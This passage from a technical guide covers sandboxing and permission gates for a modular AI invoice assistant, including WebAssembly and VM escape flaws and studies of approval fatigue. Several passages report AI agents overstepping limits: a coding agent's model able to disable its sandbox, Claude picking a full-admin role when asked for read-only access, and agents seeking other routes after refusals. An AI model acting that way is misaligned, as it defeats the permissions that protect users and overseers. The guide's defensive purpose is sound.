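| Conversion of flag values | Host crashes | Moderate, 5.6 |
| Cranelift on x86-64 | Crash, or a read outside the sandbox whose result goes unused | Moderate, 4.1 |
| Winch | Host data leaks through 64-bit tables | Low, 2.3 |
| Pool of reusable memory | Data leaks from one module instance to another | Low, 2.3 |
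| Version 43.0.0 only | The fault that the user reported | Low |

Both critical flaws let a module escape its sandbox. OSV's *CVE-2026-34971* (2026) describes the one in Cranelift on ARM64 processors. The compiled code calculated an address twice, once for the bounds check and once for the access. An incorrect condition in the compiler allowed a shortcut in the second calculation that sometimes gave a different result. The check could therefore pass for one address while the processor used another, which let the module read and write any of the host's memory. The fix corrects the condition so that the compiler uses the shortcut only where both results agree.

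This flaw affected only modules with 64-bit memories, and only on hosts that had turned off Wasmtime's protection against Spectre, a family of attacks on processors. That protection is on by default, according to JuliaLang's *Wasmtime*, an advisory for users of the Julia language.

The escape in Winch was possible because Winch stored a 32-bit position in a 64-bit register and wrongly assumed that the upper half was always empty. OSV's *CVE-2026-34987* (2026) reports a working demonstration on ARM64 but only a theoretical one on x86-64. Neither critical flaw affected Cranelift on x86-64, the combination that most production systems have used.

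Researchers had formally verified Cranelift's rules for choosing machine instructions and published the proofs at peer-reviewed conferences. But those proofs covered an older version of the compiler. The faulty condition arrived with version 32.0.0, and nobody had updated the mathematical model to match. When the team updated it, the verifier flagged the same bug. The team now plans to run the verification on every change to these rules.

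Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs, also had gaps. The text-conversion tests covered only valid text, and no continuous fuzzing ran on ARM64. Judging an engine therefore requires knowing which version, processor and settings its proofs and tests cover.

### Escapes found after April

The April search produced most of its results in the first week and nothing new in the third, but serious flaws remained in the code. In October, the maintainers published two more critical advisories, both rated 9.9 (summarised in The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes*, 2026). Both flaws were in Cranelift, and one affected every processor architecture in the default configuration.

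Cranelift numbers the intermediate values in a function and packs each number into a fixed-size bit field. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115889* (2026), an entry in a threat database, Cranelift did not check these numbers against their maximum, so a function with enough values made them overflow without an error. The compiler then referred to the wrong value and could produce code that broke out of the sandbox. The other flaw affected only ARM64, where an extremely large jump table could send a jump to the wrong place.

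The first of these flaws was fixed in versions from 43.0.0 onward, and 43.0.0 was out by 9 April, but the long-term 36 line did not get the fix until October. The project doesn't carry ordinary fixes back to older lines, so the developers had probably corrected the fault in the main code without recognising it as a security problem. An operator who installed the recommended 36.0.7 in April was exposed for about six months to an escape that worked in the default configuration.

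In December, OffSeq's *Cranelift* (2026) listed another overflow, in jump distances, with a score of 9.8. The score may overstate the danger, because it assumes an attacker who needs no privileges, while compiler flaws of this kind normally require the attacker to supply a module. The fixed versions are 36.0.24, 48.0.11, 50.0.4 and 51.0.1.

stack.watch's *Bytecodealliance*, which compiles entries from the US vulnerability database, counted 65 vulnerabilities in the Alliance's products in 2026 by mid-November, against 6 in all of 2025. Better search tools probably explain much of the increase. Most of the recent entries let a module crash or exhaust the host, but some are escapes, including one in which a mistyped callback could overwrite the host's stack. Several others bypass checks on file access, such as one involving trailing slashes that RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths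 or symlinks contain trailing slashes* rates 8.8.

The Hacker News found no reports of attacks using the October flaws, and exploiting either one requires a module that the attacker controls. For the invoice assistant, the danger comes mainly from a parser downloaded from a public registry. A module with no malicious code could also contain code that the compiler translates wrongly. A malicious attachment might then trigger the fault, but the attacker would need some luck.

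Patching has become more urgent because attackers can use the same search tools. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21* (Crichton, 2026) gave users a day's notice of a high-severity fix. A few days earlier, a participant in the discussion recorded in *Stream* (Crichton, Schneidereit and Wingo, 2026) had suggested ending such notices, since a language model might find the flaw from the announcement alone. Wasmtime supports ordinary releases for two months and long-term releases for two years. A builder who cannot rebuild and redeploy the core within a day or two of a release should put a second sandbox around the engine.

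### Processes and containers

The processor's hardware keeps each operating-system process's memory separate from that of other processes. To do anything outside its own memory, such as read a file, a process makes a system call to the kernel. The kernel normally decides whether to allow the call based on the process's user account, so a separate process still has that account's ambient authority.

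A system-call filter removes most of this access. On Linux, this is usually done with seccomp. The program that starts the module installs a list of permitted calls, and the kernel checks every call against it. A forbidden call returns an error or ends the process, and a process cannot loosen its own filter. The filter can check a call's number and numeric arguments but not text that an argument points to, so it can block a module from opening any files but cannot allow one file name and forbid another.

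The core can get around this limit by opening the necessary files and connections itself and passing them to the module already open. A parser that receives the attachment through one pipe and returns its result through another needs little more than permission to read, write, allocate memory and exit. If such a parser tries to open a network connection, something is wrong, and the core should log the attempt and stop the module.

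Linux containers are ordinary processes with a restricted view of the machine. Namespaces, a kernel feature, give the processes in a container their own file tree, process list and network addresses. Control groups limit their memory and processor time. Container software such as Docker usually also filters their calls to the host's kernel, but loosely, because the filter has to suit most programs. A container makes it easy to run a parser with all its libraries, but the code inside can still make hundreds of different kernel calls. A flaw in how the kernel handles any of them could let that code escape the container.

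Neither a filtered process nor a container can stop a module from misusing what the operator shares with it. For example, a module in a container with access to Docker's control socket can start a new container that mounts the host's entire disk. An auditor should read the list of shared folders and sockets before anything else.

### gVisor and small virtual machines

gVisor, developed at Google, puts a second kernel between a containerised program and the host. It intercepts the program's system calls and handles them in its own code, which runs as an ordinary process and is written mostly in a memory-safe language. gVisor needs far fewer kinds of calls from the host's kernel than the program makes. A flaw in Linux's handling of some obscure call is then usually out of the module's reach. The builder has to trust gVisor's kernel and the part of the host's kernel that it still uses.

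Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, ran three agents, including OpenClaw, in separate gVisor sandboxes, along with a model server and a web browser. They also used a temporary sandbox to compile a browser package they did not trust. The demonstration comes from gVisor's own team. It shows that a lot of ordinary agent software can run in gVisor, but it does not test how well the sandboxes resist attack.

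It also included an accidental example of what a sandbox does not prevent. OpenClaw had taken a screenshot that its chat window could not display, so it uploaded the picture to a public image-hosting site and returned the link. The screenshot showed only gVisor's website, but uploading one of an invoice would have leaked data, and gVisor would have allowed it because the agent had permission to use the network.

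Virtual machines put the boundary lower, at the hardware. The module runs with its own complete kernel, and the processor keeps the virtual machine's memory separate from the host's. A program called a virtual machine monitor supplies simple virtual devices, such as a disk and a network card. Firecracker, Amazon's monitor for small virtual machines, omits most of the devices that a desktop virtual machine has. The module can take over its own kernel without affecting the host. To escape, it needs a flaw in the processor, the monitor or the parts of the host's kernel that serve the virtual machine.

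In October 2026, the researcher Paulos Yibelo found a flaw in the host's networking code. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* describes how Yibelo used it to take full control of the host from a Firecracker guest. The kernel checked a packet's header, but a later step could still change the header, and the code that used it did not check again. This resembles the Wasmtime flaw on ARM64, where the value checked also differed from the value used. Amazon listed kernels from version 4.4, released in 2016, as affected. Yibelo's team did much of the work with a language model, for under $700.

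Yibelo ran Firecracker directly as root, without the jailer, a companion program that removes the monitor's privileges and filters its system calls. Amazon said its own services were not affected. In November, Root.cz's *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD* reported a different flaw, which let a guest on an AMD processor read and change host memory. It advised operators to switch off nested virtualization (running virtual machines inside a guest) until patched kernels arrived. A parser needs neither nested virtualization nor a network card, so omitting both would have closed the two routes of attack.

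### Start-up time, memory and slowdown

Published measurements differ in age and in who made them. In *My VM is Lighter (and Safer) than your Container*, Manco, Lupu and colleagues (2017) measured about 1 ms to start a Linux process and 2.3 ms to start their own experimental virtual machine. Docker took roughly 100 times as long as the virtual machine. In *Not So Fast*, Jangda, Powers and colleagues (2019) ran a standard set of compute-heavy programs as WebAssembly in two browsers, where they were 45% to 55% slower on average than native code. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) found that system calls took 2.2 times as long under gVisor, and opening a file took 216 times as long. The figures for Firecracker come from its developers at Amazon, in *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020).

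| Sandbox | Start-up | Extra memory | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-level checks | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| WebAssembly | About 5 microseconds for a precompiled module (developers' figure, 2022) | The module's linear memory | 45–55% for heavy computation in browsers (independent) |
| Filtered process | About 1 ms (independent) | The program and its libraries | Slight, on system calls only |
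| Docker container | Roughly 200 ms (independent) | As for a process, plus container management | As for a process |
| gVisor | A container's, plus its own kernel's | Its own kernel | Slight for computation; large for file operations (independent) |
| Firecracker | Under 125 ms (vendor's figure) | Under 5 MB (vendor's figure), plus the guest's kernel and programs | Slight for computation |

These figures indicate the order of magnitude at best. gVisor's developers have since replaced its method of intercepting calls and much of its file-access code, and measurements from browsers may not apply to Wasmtime. A builder should time the real parser on a hundred real invoices in each candidate sandbox.

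### Resource limits

A module can do harm without escaping its sandbox by using up the machine's memory or processor time. The operating system or the monitor limits both for a process, a container or a virtual machine, but a WebAssembly engine has to provide its own limits. In Wasmtime, the host can give a module a limited amount of "fuel", which the compiled code reduces as it runs, or set a deadline that the code checks at intervals. Wasmtime limits memory by refusing requests to enlarge the module's linear memory.

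The weak point is work that the host does on the module's behalf. stack.watch lists several cases from 2026. In one, a module could submit a long list of events to wait for, and the host processed the list without deducting fuel. In another, values returned by a module made the host allocate at least 100 times as much memory as it counted. In each case a limit existed, but a host function did not count its own work against it. Nixpkgs security tracker's *Wasmtime WASI implementations are vulnerable to guest-controlled resource exhaustion* describes a simpler problem, where some limits were available as settings but had no useful defaults until version 42.

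The engine should therefore run in a separate process from the core. Many of the 2026 vulnerabilities crash the whole process, so if the core shares it, one bad module can stop the entire assistant. A separate process also lets the operating system limit the combined memory of the module and the host functions serving it.

Reasonable starting limits for the parser might be 20 MB per attachment, 256 MB of memory, ten seconds of running time and 64 KB for the result. After a timeout, the core should discard the whole instance, because one Wasmtime flaw could corrupt memory if the host kept using an instance it had interrupted partway through a large operation. The core should also log peak memory and running time for each attachment. If a parser that normally needs 50 MB suddenly reaches its memory limit, the cause is either a hostile file or a faulty update, and either should be investigated.

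### Side channels between modules on one machine

A module can use timing to infer data from another module on the same processor. In such a side-channel attack, the module that leaks the data isn't programmed to send it, unlike in Lampson's covert channels. Spectre, published in 2018, is the best-known example. To save time, processors start executing instructions before checking whether they should run. A processor may therefore read past the end of a module's memory before the bounds check has finished. It later discards the result, but the read leaves a trace in the cache, and a module that can time its own memory accesses may be able to infer the data from that trace.

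With Wasmtime's protection on, the compiled code replaces an out-of-range address with a harmless one, even during this early execution. Some operators turn the protection off for speed. On ARM64, turning it off also exposed them to April's critical escape. Leaving it on doesn't noticeably slow the invoice assistant.

Running modules in separate processes helps further because it keeps secrets out of the attacking code's address space, and operating systems clear some processor state when they switch between processes. The core can also withhold precise clocks from modules that don't need them, although a module with several threads can build a clock by counting. These measures don't rule out every leak, but a malicious parser would also have to get the stolen data out, and its only output is a few invoice fields whose size the core can limit.

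Separate processes are reasonably sufficient for one firm's assistant. A company that runs assistants for many customers faces a greater risk because one customer could install a hostile module to spy on another. It should give each customer a separate virtual machine, and separate hardware if the data justifies the expense.

Some leaks between modules have simpler causes. According to one of the April advisories, Wasmtime reused memory for a new instance without fully clearing the old contents. Starting a new process for each attachment prevents this, because the operating system clears memory before giving it to another process.

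### A choice for the invoice assistant

The choice for each module depends on whose code it runs, whose data it opens and what an attacker would find in its process.

| Module | Sandbox | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | WebAssembly inside a filtered process | It decodes strangers' messages and holds the mailbox credential |
| Invoice parser | WebAssembly inside a very tightly filtered process, new for each attachment | It runs outside code on hostile files and needs almost no system calls |
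| Ledger writer | Filtered process | The firm wrote it, it is short, and it receives only a few checked fields |
| Model connection | Filtered process with one connection that the core opens | The provider's library may not compile to WebAssembly |
| Supplier memory | Filtered process with access to one data folder | It stores and finds records, and never opens attachments |

If the firm replaces one of the last three with a package from a public registry, that module should also get a WebAssembly sandbox. If the parser's PDF library will not compile to WebAssembly, the parser can run in gVisor or a small virtual machine without a network card instead.

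To estimate the added delay, assume that one invoice takes 40 messages between modules, that sending each message between processes adds 0.2 ms, including the permission check, and that a native parser would need 200 ms for the attachment. The first two numbers are planning assumptions for the builder to replace with measurements.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Added delay per invoice |
|---|---|---|
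| As in the table above | 40 × 0.2 ms + 1 ms to start the parser's process + 100 ms for slower parsing | About 109 ms |
| Parser in a new Docker container, as native code | 8 ms + 200 ms | About 208 ms |
| Parser in a new Firecracker machine, as native code | 8 ms + 125 ms | About 133 ms |
| A new Firecracker machine for every message | 40 × 125 ms | 5 seconds |

If the task takes three model responses of two seconds each, the recommended arrangement lengthens it by less than 2%. Messages account for only 8 ms of the added time, so merging modules to reduce messaging would gain almost nothing. Start-up time matters more, so although the parser can start fresh for each invoice, the other four modules should keep running between invoices.

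Two nested sandboxes are worth the trouble when an attacker would need a different flaw to escape each. A malicious parser that exploits a Cranelift bug controls only its own process, and would then need a flaw in one of the few system calls the filter permits. Nesting one container inside another gives much less protection, because a single flaw in the shared Linux kernel can break both. Firecracker's jailer is in between, because it limits an attacker who has taken over the monitor but depends on the same host kernel that contained Yibelo's flaw.

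The outer sandbox must also stay narrow once the inner one is running inside it. To run Docker inside gVisor, Perot and Chen had to allow raw network packets and shared sockets, which gave the code in that sandbox more to attack. A WebAssembly engine also needs an exception, because it compiles modules into new executable memory, which a strict filter would normally forbid. The core can avoid this by compiling each module once, at installation, in a separate sandboxed process. Before it opens the attachment, the parser's process loads the compiled code and gives up the right to create more executable memory.

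## Declaring and enforcing permissions

Most modules need some access outside their sandbox to be useful. The supplier memory has to reach its data folder, and the mail reader has to reach a mail server. The core can grant this access in two ways. It can keep a list of what each module may do and check every request against it, or it can give the module a capability for each resource and no other way to reach anything.

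### Access lists and capabilities

With an access list, the module names the resource it wants, for example with a file path. The permission gate works out what the name refers to, looks for a matching entry and refuses the request if it finds none. This is secure only if the gate and the operating system interpret the name the same way.

With a capability, the core opens the resource and gives the module a handle, usually a small number that indexes a table the core keeps for that module. The module cannot forge a handle, because a number it makes up refers to nothing unless the core has filled in that row of the table.

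The difference matters most when one module acts for another. Suppose the planner can have the supplier memory export its records to a file. Under an access list, the planner sends a path, and the supplier memory opens it with its own rights. A manipulated planner could send the path of the supplier database itself, and the export would overwrite the database, making the supplier memory a confused deputy. Under capabilities, the planner has to send a handle for the output file, and it can only send a handle it already holds.

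With an access list, an auditor can see everyone who may write to the ledger, and the core can withdraw a right by deleting a row. Access lists also suit resources that nobody could have opened in advance, such as a web address that first comes up during a task. But capabilities fit nearly all of the invoice assistant's resources (the data folder, the mail connection, the model provider), because the builder knows them at start-up.

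### WASI

WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, is a standard set of host functions for files, network connections, clocks and similar services. As its *Security* document describes, WASI gives a program no ambient authority, so the host must grant each kind of access explicitly.

In WASI Preview 1, a module imports functions for reading and writing, but they work only on files and folders the host opened for it at start-up. In Preview 2, files, the network, clocks and random numbers are separate imports, and the host supplies only those it has granted. A reviewer can list a program's imports without running it.

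Preview 2 also required a program to pass a network handle into each call that used the network. Preview 3 drops this requirement, and the host grants network access to the program as a whole. This makes programs simpler to write, but a library inside a program with network access can now use the network without its caller passing it a handle. A builder who wants to keep a library offline should put it in a separate module.

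A module without ambient authority is easier to reason about because its grants limit what it can affect. If the parser ran as an ordinary program, a reviewer would have to know its code, its libraries, the rights of its user account and what else is on the machine to work out what it could affect. The answer would change when someone connected a network drive. Under WASI, the reviewer reads the imports and the handles, and the answer holds even if an attacker replaces all of the parser's code, provided that the sandbox engine and the host functions are sound.

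A WASI host can still grant too much. The import list shows that a module uses files, but the host decides which folders to attach. If the host attaches the user's whole home folder, the module regains most of its ambient authority.

### One file request through Astrid's gate

The Astrid gate uses an access list, although Astrid's manifests list the permissions in a table named `[capabilities]`. Astrid OS's *astrid-capsule 0.5.0* contains the gate's code, and the documentation for version 0.8.0 describes the same steps. Suppose the supplier memory runs as a capsule in the workspace `/srv/invoices` and needs one supplier's record.

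1. When the capsule loads, the core reads its manifest, which contains `fs_read = ["cwd://suppliers"]`. The gate assumes that the user approved this entry at installation.
2. The gate translates the entry into a real path, `/srv/invoices/suppliers`. It does this once, at loading, and first resolves any symbolic links (files that point to other locations) in the workspace's own path.
3. The capsule asks to read `/srv/invoices/suppliers/meyer.json`. The gate refuses any path that contains `..`, which means "go up one folder", because such a path can begin in a permitted folder and end outside it.
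4. The gate compares the path with the permitted prefix, one folder name at a time. This path matches. A path into `/srv/invoices/suppliers-old` would not, although its text begins with the same characters.
5. After a match, the host function goes on to read the file. Otherwise the capsule gets an error that names the capsule and the path, which is also what the core should log.

The comparison uses the text of the requested path and does not follow symbolic links, so other code in the runtime has to ensure that a link inside `suppliers` doesn't lead outside that directory. An auditor should find that code before relying on the gate.

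The early gate in Astrid OS's *astrid-capsule 0.1.1* was weaker. Its file check compared prefixes but did not reject `..`, and a `*` in the manifest matched every path on the machine. The later gate limits `*` to the workspace, so a capsule with that entry cannot read the keys that Astrid stores in the user's home folder. Version 0.8.0 also resolves `home://` separately for each user, so a capsule serving two people uses the home folder of whoever made the request.

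### What the gate denies and permits by default

The table combines the code of version 0.5.0 with the interface and manifest format of 0.8.0.

| Request | Default | Scope of an entry in the manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Read or write a file | Deny | `*` covers the workspace only |
| Make a web request | Deny | `*` covers every host; a domain includes its subdomains |
| Start a program on the host | Deny | The named program, with any arguments |
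| Accept incoming connections | Deny | Any non-empty entry is enough |
| Open a direct network connection | Deny | One host and port |
| Look up or change user identities | Deny | A higher level includes the lower ones |
| Publish or receive messages | Deny | The listed topics |
| Register an uplink, a link to a chat platform such as Telegram | Permit | A separate flag controls access |

Astrid OS's stated reason for the uplink exception is compatibility with existing gates, and a separate flag already limits which capsules can register an uplink. But because of the exception, if the author of a new gate forgets the uplink check, the gate approves every uplink request and probably nobody notices. Forgetting the check for direct connections would instead remove a feature from capsules, and somebody would complain.

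Some entries allow more than they appear to. The web check in version 0.5.0 receives the request's method, such as GET for fetching data or POST for sending it, but ignores it. A module with permission to fetch exchange rates from a site can therefore also upload invoices there. Restricting the method would help only a little, because a module can still put data in the address it fetches.

The network check also examines only the literal host name and port, before the core looks up the numerical address. Whoever controls the domain chooses the address that the lookup returns, and could choose one inside the firm's own network. Astrid therefore runs another check on the kernel side after the gate approves the name. An auditor should confirm that the core connects to the same address it checked, without looking up the name again. The log should record the name and address together so that an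 auditor can spot a public provider's name that leads to a private address.

Astrid OS notes that the loader silently ignores fields it does not recognise, so misspelled and outdated entries can go unnoticed. A misspelled permission does little harm, because the gate denies the request. Ignoring a safeguard is more harmful. For example, Astrid removed an `[[interceptor]]` table that attached a capsule's function to a type of message. If the firm had used that table to attach its bank-account check, the capsule would still load after the update, but the check would never run. A core should refuse to load a manifest with unknown fields.

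### A manifest for the invoice parser

The following manifest is for the invoice assistant's own core. It uses Astrid's layout and adds a `[limits]` table, which Astrid lacks. The build tool fills in the hash.

```toml
[package]
name = "invoice-parser"
version = "1.4.0"

[[component]]
file = "parser.wasm"
hash = "HASH-OF-PARSER-WASM"

[subscribe]
"attachment.ready" = { handler = "parse" }

[publish]
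"invoice.parsed" = {}

[capabilities]
net = []
fs_read = []
fs_write = []
host_process = []

[limits]
attachment_mb = 20
memory_mb = 256
seconds = 10
result_kb = 64
```

The core denies whatever the manifest leaves out, so the four empty lists don't change the permissions, but they show the reviewer that the author considered each one. The limits are also requests, and the operator can set lower ones. A compromised parser with this manifest can still return false fields for the attachment it was given or use up its ten seconds.

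A version like the next one could come from an honest developer in a hurry.

```toml
[package]
name = "invoice-parser"
version = "1.5.0"

[[component]]
file = "parser.wasm"

[subscribe]
"attachment.ready" = { handler = "parse" }
"invoice.*" = { handler = "learn" }

[publish]
"invoice.*" = {}
"ledger.*" = {}

[capabilities]
net = ["*"]
fs_read = ["home://"]
fs_write = ["*"]
host_process = ["python3"]
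```

| Change | Possible innocent reason | What a compromised parser gains |
|---|---|---|
| No hash | One less step in each build | Whoever can write to the folder can replace the parser without a new approval |
| Receives `invoice.*` | Learning from corrections | A view of every invoice, including those that another parser handled |
| Publishes `ledger.*` | Saving a step | Direct requests to the ledger writer, without the planner or the bank-account check |
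| `net = ["*"]` | Fetching exchange rates | A way to send any data it holds to any host |
| `fs_read = ["home://"]` | Reading templates | Everything in the user's Astrid folder, including other modules' settings |
| `fs_write = ["*"]` | Saving temporary images | The power to change any file in the workspace, including supplier records |
| `host_process = ["python3"]` | Running a text-recognition script | Any Python program, outside the sandbox |
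| No limits | Large scans kept failing | The machine's memory and processor time |

The Python entry makes most of the others redundant. Astrid's gate checks only the start of the command, so permission to run `python3` allows any script to run with all the rights of the core's account. The list of host programs is therefore the most important line of a manifest to review. Permissions to read files and use the network can also do more harm together than separately, which a line-by-line review will miss.

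### Why permissions end up too wide

Developers often publish one large set of tools for all users. For example, *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) counts more than 90 tools in GitHub's official MCP server, including some that delete files or logs. Most agent programs give users no easy way to select a safe subset, and almost all enable new tools automatically when the server adds them. A user's approval may therefore cover a deletion tool that the server added later.

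Permissions also accumulate. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes servers that request new rights for each new feature but keep them after the feature is removed. It also lists a mail-summarising tool that can also send and delete mail.

Models also do not reliably pick the narrower option. ToolPrivBench tests what a model does when an ordinary tool fails temporarily and a more powerful substitute is available. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that an untrained model used more authority than necessary in 45.2% of cases. With an instruction to respect privileges, the rate was 41.2% for that model and 37.9% for a model trained to use fewer rights. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case from the company's own work in which Claude was asked to set up read-only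 access to billing and chose a role with full administrative control. An automated reviewer blocked the request.

Even a careful approver may find no single smallest set of permissions for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. On Microsoft Graph, the company's interface to mail, files and calendars, 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks had several minimal sets, which always authorised different operations, compared with 3.2% for Google. For example, a mail reader might need either read access to an entire mailbox, which exposes more mail, or full access to one shared folder, which allows deletion.

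A simple risk rating often hides such a difference. Microsoft's own scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches the addresses of 355 operations and one that reaches 11. The study recommends showing the approver the alternatives. For the invoice assistant, somebody should choose once, when the firm sets up the mail reader, and write the reason next to the manifest entry.

### Four permissions that failed in practice

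A narrow manifest is useless if the core does not enforce it. Four published vulnerabilities show different ways in which enforcement has failed.

wasmCloud is a platform that runs WebAssembly modules, which it calls actors, and links them to services. An actor had to declare which kinds of incoming call it could receive. Tenable's entry for CVE-2022-21707 explains that the host never verified these declarations when a call arrived, so an actor could receive calls it had no authorisation for. The list existed, but no code consulted it at that point. In the invoice assistant, a similar gap would let the parser receive messages meant for the ledger writer, even under the narrow manifest.

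cap-std is a Rust library that gives programs capability-style access to files, so it does without a list of permitted paths. It still has to interpret names inside a permitted folder. Windows reserves certain names, such as COM1, for devices like modems and printers. cap-std blocked those names, but as Chainguard's *CVE-2024-51756* describes, it missed variants written with superscript digits, which Windows treats as device names too. A program that accepted file names from strangers could therefore open a device instead of a file. The mail reader would be exposed in this way if it saved attachments under the names that senders chose.

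Boxlite runs untrusted code in containers inside small virtual machines. It could share a folder with a container as read-only, but it left the container with the Linux kernel rights needed to change how folders are attached. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-46695* (2026), malicious code could therefore override the read-only setting by attaching the folder again as writable. The vulnerability received the maximum severity score of 10.

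OpenClaude is an open-source coding agent that runs shell commands in a sandbox. The model could switch the sandbox off by setting an argument of the shell tool. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42074* (2026), which refers to the project's original advisory GHSA-m77w-p5jj-xmhg, notes that OpenClaude's threat model classed the model as untrusted. The default settings also allowed commands to run outside the sandbox, so injected text could cause arbitrary code to run on the user's machine. OSV's *CVE-2026-42074* (2026) lists every release from 0.1.6 to 0.5.0 as affected.

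| Case | Fixed in | Repair to apply in any core | Telltale sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| wasmCloud: nobody checked the declared rights | 0.52.2 | Check the receiver's permissions on every delivery, as well as the sender's | A delivered message whose topic is missing from the receiver's manifest |
| cap-std: the check did not recognise a name | 3.4.1 | Let the core choose file names, and accept only ordinary files | A file request that ends at a device, or a name with unusual characters |
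| Boxlite: read-only was not enforced | 0.9.0 | Enforce read-only outside the sandbox, and remove the right to attach folders | A changed hash in a read-only folder, or any attempt to attach one |
| OpenClaude: the model could set the switch | 0.5.1 | Keep security settings out of tool arguments, and make the strict setting the default | A tool argument that changes permissions, or a command running outside any sandbox |

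Astrid's handling of passwords avoids OpenClaude's mistake. An operator can store a password for one user or share it among all users of the machine. The manifest format has a field for this choice, but the loader deliberately skips it, and only an operator's command can change the setting. Otherwise, according to Astrid OS, a malicious capsule could mark its credentials as shared and obtain everyone's. Neither a module nor the model should be able to write any setting that limits the module.

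### One-time and standing approval

The core refers a decision to a person when it depends on circumstances that nobody can specify in a manifest in advance, such as whether a supplier really has a new bank account. The person can approve a single request or give a standing approval that covers later requests of the same kind, for a session or indefinitely.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. The commercial agents tended either to ask the user constantly or to leave decisions to a model that reviewed each action, with little for the user to see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission policy, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance.

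Frequent prompts make people careless. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless. But in a controlled study for the company, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for its automated reviewer, which caught 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose because they weren't working on their own code, but this doesn't explain the decline within a session as easily as it explains the low overall rate.

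Reports from actual use support this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. Human review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not convey what the command would do. For example, a user who approves a command that runs a setup script also approves whatever the script contains. Some reports fall into both groups. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts, especially under time pressure.

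Standing rules work only if they decide whether an action is allowed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group reviewed every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

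| Group | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model reviews first | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Own standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Participants with standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still made most decisions later. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under standing rules, participants had approved 133 by hand. The 16 "never" rules blocked all 31 actions they covered.

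The study was only a simulation, and Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that approved everything remained statistically reliable. It is also unclear why people with standing rules approved more, though they may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out anything serious. For builders, the useful result is that an "ask" rule postpones the decision to a moment when the person may be less careful, so the rule should be "allow" or "never" where the answer is already known. For example, the rule for the parser's network access should be "never".

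A model that reviews actions can reduce the number of prompts, but it cannot replace the gate. Anthropic's reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the company's own study. In Claude Code, fixed permission rules apply before the reviewer sees a request. The reviewer also sets aside rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, which many users have written. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports 5% for rules that allow any command and another 43% for rules that allow an interpreter such as Python, which gives nearly the same access.

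Narrow permissions also do not keep an agent to its task. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked. Agents also commonly look for another route after a refusal, so the core should stop an agent that is refused repeatedly. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The invoice assistant's tasks are much more uniform, so it could stop at the second refusal.

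### Prompts per day under two policies

Suppose the firm receives 30 invoices a day. For each one, the assistant reads a message, parses an attachment, looks up the supplier, checks for duplicates and adds a ledger entry. About two invoices a day have a new or changed bank account. Once in a five-day week, a module requests something outside its manifest.

| | Ask about every action | Ask about exceptions only |
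|---|---|---|
| Routine prompts | 30 × 5 = 150 | 0 |
| Bank-account prompts | Included above | 2 |
| Requests outside the manifest | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total per day | About 150 | About 2 |
| Time per prompt | 10 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Total time | 25 minutes | About 4.5 minutes |

Under the second policy, the person can spend twelve times as long on each decision and still save 20 minutes a day. The policy cuts prompts by more than the 84% that Anthropic reports from sandboxing Claude Code internally, which would leave 24 of the 150 prompts. One would expect a smaller reduction for coding because it is less predictable than bookkeeping.

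The testers' refusal rates give a rough idea of the effect on security. Suppose one prompt is fraudulent and equally likely to come at any point in the day's sequence. If the person catches 17% of bad requests among the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, the chance of catching it in a day with 150 prompts is (50 × 17% + 100 × 5%) / 150, or 9%. With two prompts a day, the chance is 17%. These rates were measured on dangerous shell commands, not requests involving bank accounts, and the sudden drop at 50 is a simplification.

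Even so, 17% would mean missing five frauds out of six. Fewer prompts make a person careful only if the prompt also helps them decide. The core should show the old and new account numbers side by side, name the document the new one came from, and require the person to confirm that they called the supplier on a phone number from an earlier record. A person can feasibly make two such calls a day, but not 150.

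Under the second policy, the assistant enters 28 invoices a day without anyone checking them. That risk is acceptable here because the ledger writer can only add entries and a person still approves each payment. Setting up the permissions also takes work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. For an assistant whose modules rarely change, most of that work comes at the start.

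### Revoking a permission

Michael and Roesner found that the commercial agents let users change permissions later, while the academic proposals mostly overlooked this. The core revokes a permission by deleting an entry from a list or a row from a module's table of handles. The next request should then fail, but the old permission often survives in a copy.

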